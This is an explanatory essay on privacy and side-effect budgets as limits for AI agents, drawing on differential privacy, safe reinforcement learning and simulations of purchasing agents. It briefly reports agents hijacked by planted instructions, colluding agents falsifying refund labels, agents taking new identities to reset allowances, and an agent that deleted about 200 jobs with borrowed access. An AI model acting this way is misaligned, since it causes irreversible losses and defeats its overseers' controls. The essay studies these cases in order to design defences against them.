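People have to choose the size of the budget, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *Your bids are showing* (2026), a proposal for publishing power plants' offers to an electricity market, examines budgets from 1 to 30 and selects 4 and 10 for closer study, after weighing how useful the data would be against what an attacker could learn. It also suggests publishing monthly instead of daily. The noise needed in each release grows with the square root of the number of releases, so each of 12 monthly releases needs less than a fifth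 as much noise as each of 365 daily ones.

*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes choosing the budget by first deciding how much an attacker may learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has a disease. With ε = 1, the published results can raise that to at most 2.7%. For the hundred queries above, the maximum is 85% if ε is 6.31 and 99.6% if it is 10. An organisation that would tolerate 10% could allow an ε of up to 2.4. Someone still has to decide what level is tolerable, as with cancer risk.

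*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) found that privacy budgets vary widely among commercial uses and warned that companies might advertise differential privacy with budgets so large that the guarantee means little. A public registry now lists deployments of differential privacy. Harvard SEAS traces the idea to a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A similar registry for AI limits would at least let outsiders compare those limits.

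Apple's early differential privacy system renewed its privacy budget every day, so the total privacy loss it permitted kept growing. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) took the software apart for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* and found that each item sent to Apple, such as an emoji, had a privacy loss (ε) of only 1 or 2. But the system permitted a total of 16 a day across four uses and let unused amounts roll over. Over a year, the permitted total reached 5,840, far too high for any meaningful guarantee. One of the four uses did not seem to work on Macs yet, so a Mac could reach only 6 a day. The reports also carried no user identifiers, which may make it harder to combine one person's data, though the formal total does not account for this.

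A low total can also mislead. Cyffers describes researchers who train a model on "public" data first and count only the later training on private data. If the two datasets overlap, the total leaves out some of the privacy loss. An AI operator could likewise meet its limit by deciding that certain actions don't count.

Strict budgets can also reduce accuracy. Cyffers reports accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, of about 90% without privacy protection and 39% with an ε of 8.

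### What happens when many parties share a budget

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026) is a draft web standard that would let advertisers measure whether their ads lead to sales without tracking people from site to site. The user's browser keeps the privacy budget. The draft originally relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser, renewed at a regular interval such as a week.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that when each advertiser has its own budget, an advertiser can learn more about a person than its budget is supposed to allow, even if advertisers never cooperate. What one advertiser learns affects how it bids for ads, which affects what people see and buy, which becomes data for another advertiser. A single budget across all advertisers prevents this.

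A shared budget creates a different problem, because a hostile site can use it up. In an example from Tholoniat and colleagues, each advertiser may use up to 0.5, and all of them together may use up to 4. A malicious page could send a visitor through eight fake sites and exhaust the budget in one visit. Honest advertisers would then get empty reports. Limiting how much anyone can use in a short time stops a sudden attack, but the attacker can still drain the budget slowly.

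Their solution ties use of the budget to what real people do. Each site gets a quota, and one click can let only two or three new sites start using the budget. The draft standard has adopted this method.

A company's AI agents could face the same attack if they shared an allowance for permanent deletions. A hijacked agent could use up the allowance and stop the others from working. Separate quotas for each agent would limit the damage, as long as the hijacked agent couldn't create new agents with their own quotas.

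### An average is weaker than a cap

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have a cumulative budget too. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cite *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam and colleagues, as a method for capping total safety cost while training a single agent. In the usual formulation, the agent maximises its expected total reward, subject to

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost of step t and E means the average over many runs. An agent that costs nothing in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth has an average of 10, so it satisfies a limit of d = 10. The people affected by the hundredth run get little comfort from the other 99.

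If costs can't be negative, a limit on the average does somewhat restrict how many runs can have high costs. With an average of 10, at most a tenth of runs can cost 100 or more. But to guarantee by this reasoning alone that no more than 1% of runs reach 10, the designer would have to set the limit d at 0.1 instead of 10.

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY framework has the same weakness because they define AI risk as expected harm. A guaranteed loss of $10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million use up the same amount of the framework's budget.

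*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit for spending on tokens. One simulated system charged a penalty for each unit of cost, which Besanson tuned so that average spending matched the budget. It went over budget in 91.5% of runs. The other system refused any action whose forecast cost was more than the money left. It never went over budget, and it used 99.9% of the money. The tuning probably contributed to the 91.5% figure, since a system whose spending was spread evenly around the budget would exceed it in about half of runs, though that is still far too often for a cap.

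A check before each action is only as reliable as its forecast of the action's cost. Besanson used records of real chatbot conversations to test a safety margin meant to cover the token cost 95% of the time. When the margin was calculated from a bell curve, it covered the cost only 92% of the time, because large underestimates were more common than the curve predicts. Basing the margin directly on past forecasting errors raised coverage to 95.2%. However, most side effects are not as easy to check afterwards as token costs.

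### The irreversibility budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation is a closer test of a side-effect budget. In it, fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, while their company can tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day.

The account charges each order before the agent places it. In the simulation, if a purchase turns out to be a mistake, the company recovers an average of 75% of the order's value and loses the other 25%. To be cautious, the account charges 52% of the order's value, the 95th percentile of possible losses. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, though the average loss if it is a mistake is $3,750.

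The agent never sets its own charge. Trusted software outside the agent identifies the type of action and looks up the price, and it charges an action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. It then approves the order only if

amount already spent + amount reserved + new charge ≤ budget

for the agent, its team of agents and the whole company. Reserving the money matters because agents act at the same time. If $10,000 is left, two agents could each see it and place orders with charges of $8,000. With reservations, the second agent finds only $2,000.

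In each simulated day, the agents propose about 25 purchases at scattered times. Then an alert raises their interest in buying, and they propose about 125 more in a twentieth of a day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran this simulation 300 times. With only the $50,000 cap and a limit on how often each agent could buy, losses exceeded the tolerance in every run and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared account, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about 0.48 times that amount.

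The individual limits got worse as the number of agents grew:

| Number of agents | Losses with individual limits | Losses with the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times ($12 million) | About 0.48 times |

The 0.48 is the average loss divided by the charge (25% / 52%). The company leaves about half its tolerance unused for safety. It could use more of the tolerance by setting the budget above it, but when the budget was twice the tolerance, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

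The shared account also limited how much an attacker could transfer by splitting $1.5 million into small orders. Individual limits let the full amount through. The shared account let through $459,000, no matter how small the orders were, and $200,000 when no agent could use more than 5% of the budget.

Stopping the agents once the company had observed too many losses worked less well. Total losses came to 1.03 times the tolerance if the company saw them instantly, and 2.2 times if it saw them after a delay as long as the buying rush. Silent failures like those Bajaj studied stay hidden for much longer, so a shutdown triggered by known losses would often come too late.

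The account interfered with useful work. All the routine orders before the rush went through, but only 14% of those during the rush did, and later orders had to wait for the budget to refill. When a supervisor could approve up to 50 further purchases, 93% of the later work went ahead, adding $75,000 of exposure that the company recorded as deliberately approved.

### How the shared account failed

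The account limits only the charges, so real losses can still exceed the tolerance if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, which is equivalent to doubling the budget, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. A full account then allows average losses of 0.96 times the tolerance, so ordinary variation pushes many runs over it.

Charging too much is easier to notice than charging too little. At four times the correct charge, the agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases, measured by value, and someone would soon complain. An undercharged account looks normal until losses occur. This supports erring on the high side when setting charges, as toxicologists err on the side of caution with uncertainty factors.

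False labels were worse. When colluding agents got final transfers labeled as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The design tries to prevent this by assigning labels outside the agent, but whoever maintains the labels can still make a mistake.

Correlated losses are the hardest problem. The charges assume that the company can recover 75% of an order on average, whatever happens to the other orders. But if every agent buys the same product in the same rush, the company may struggle to resell any of it. With average recovery during the rush reduced to 25%, the average loss rose to 75% of an order's value, while the charge stayed at 52%. Although the account showed nothing wrong, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

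Raising the charges when a rush begins would help only if it happened almost immediately. The agents propose about two and a half orders in each of the rush's fifty time steps, so at $7,800 an order they can use up nearly $100,000 of the budget in five steps. With a five-step delay, losses still went over budget in 39% of runs, and with a ten-step delay the new charges made no difference.

Resetting the budget also lets losses through. An attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods got 72% of it past the account. A second limit on the whole campaign, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, didn't solve this because it either stopped all work or changed nothing. A long-term limit may still be right for permanent harm, but its size is hard to choose.

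Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence that real agents act alike, using 38,452 records from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, the agents received the same task, which unsurprisingly largely determined the external action they took. The other test is more informative because its agents had different tasks. When researchers planted a malicious instruction where every agent would find it, an average of 84% of the agents took the same external action. These records support the idea that shared triggers produce shared behaviour, but they don't show how much money anyone could recover afterwards.

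The simulation can't show that a company could set the charges correctly in practice. Its designers chose the distribution of losses and calculated the charges from it, so the charges in the main experiment were correct by construction. A real operator would have to estimate them from refunds, complaints and failed recoveries, and would often learn about the worst losses last. The results are good evidence that a shared account can catch a pattern that individual limits miss, but much weaker evidence about whether it would keep real losses within the tolerance.

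### When one loss exceeds the whole budget

In the simulation, the $50,000 cap on each order kept any single purchase from losing more than a fifth of the tolerance. Without such a cap, a running total can fail on the first bad action.

Suppose two systems each take 1,000 actions a year under a loss budget of $20,000:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each action | Always $10 | $100,000 with a chance of 1 in 10,000, otherwise nothing |
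| Average loss per year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of exceeding the budget in a year | 0% | 9.5% |
| Loss if it exceeds the budget | Not applicable | At least $100,000 |

The systems have the same average loss, but system B usually has no loss in a year. When it does have one, that single loss is five times the budget, and the operator would have seen no warning in the account.

Counting each action against the budget at its 95th-percentile loss makes this worse, because that loss is zero for system B. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this measure, called value-at-risk, has flaws, and mention an alternative called expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For system B, that is $200 an action, so the operator could allow only 100 actions a year instead of 1,000. This would cut the chance of a disaster to about 1% but would not reduce its size.

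Real losses usually come in many sizes. Imagine 1,000 losses of $10, and suppose that each time losses become ten times larger, they become five times rarer:

- 1,000 losses of $10 add up to $10,000
- 200 losses of $100 add up to $20,000
- 40 losses of $1,000 add up to $40,000
- 8 losses of $10,000 add up to $80,000

The eight largest losses make up more than half the total, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. If larger losses instead became a hundred times rarer at each step, the small ones would make up most of the total and a running account would work well. Workplace dust is closer to this second case, since a worker can't inhale a year's worth in one breath.

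A side-effect budget therefore also needs a ceiling on the worst plausible loss from any one action, whatever the probability of that loss. An operator can often estimate the size of the loss more easily than its probability, because an agent can't delete files it has no access to or spend more than the account holds. In the example, a ceiling of $5,000 would allow system A as it is and force the operator to redesign system B. The running total would still be necessary, since an agent could get around the ceiling by splitting one large action into many small ones.

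### Limits for agents in 2026

Some companies have started to use simple limits of this kind. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, describes the practice of engineers at Anthropic, where Malhotra works. An agent there tried to delete computing jobs it had classed as unneeded. An error removed the filter that should have selected those jobs, so the command matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. No permission check stopped it because it was using Malhotra's access rights.

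Afterwards, a neighbouring team capped the number of deletions per hour. The allowance refills automatically, so routine clean-up continues without anyone's approval. A person can override the cap, but not from inside an agent's session.

A cap that refills limits the speed of harm more than the total. If it allowed 30 deletions an hour, the faulty agent could still have deleted all 200 jobs within seven hours, though someone would probably have noticed in that time. The cap's effect also depends on how a team divides up the allowance. This cap applies separately to each type of resource and each section of the computer system. If the 200 jobs had been spread across 20 engineers' separate sections, with about ten jobs in each, a cap of 30 per section would not have prevented any of the deletions.

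Malhotra also warns against letting agents state their own identity. An agent that has used up its allowance could give a new name and receive a new allowance. At Anthropic, a separate program labels each request with the agent's identity, and any jobs the agent starts inherit the label. This solves much the same problem that fake advertisers create for the browser's privacy budget.

Alarms on total activity can catch problems that limits on individual actions miss. Another Anthropic agent opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning it opened far more than usual, and the count set off an alarm. Each investigation seemed reasonable on its own, but dozens of the failures had the same cause. The engineers then told the agent to look for shared causes first. Malhotra says a written instruction like this works about 80% of the time, which is good enough to reduce wasted effort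 but too unreliable to prevent permanent damage.

The engineers rely on people instead of a numerical allowance for actions whose mistakes are hard to see. An agent may switch a software test back on, because a wrong decision produces visible failures, but it may not switch one off, because that could hide a bug. Actions that the agent can't undo, or that could do too much damage, also need approval from someone else.

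Speed and cost don't seem to be serious obstacles to keeping a fuller account. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system takes about 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, though a version that survived crashes and worked across many computers would be slower. Deciding how much to charge for each side effect is much harder. Some of the deleted jobs at Anthropic were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, so even after the accident Malhotra could not say how much work was permanently lost.
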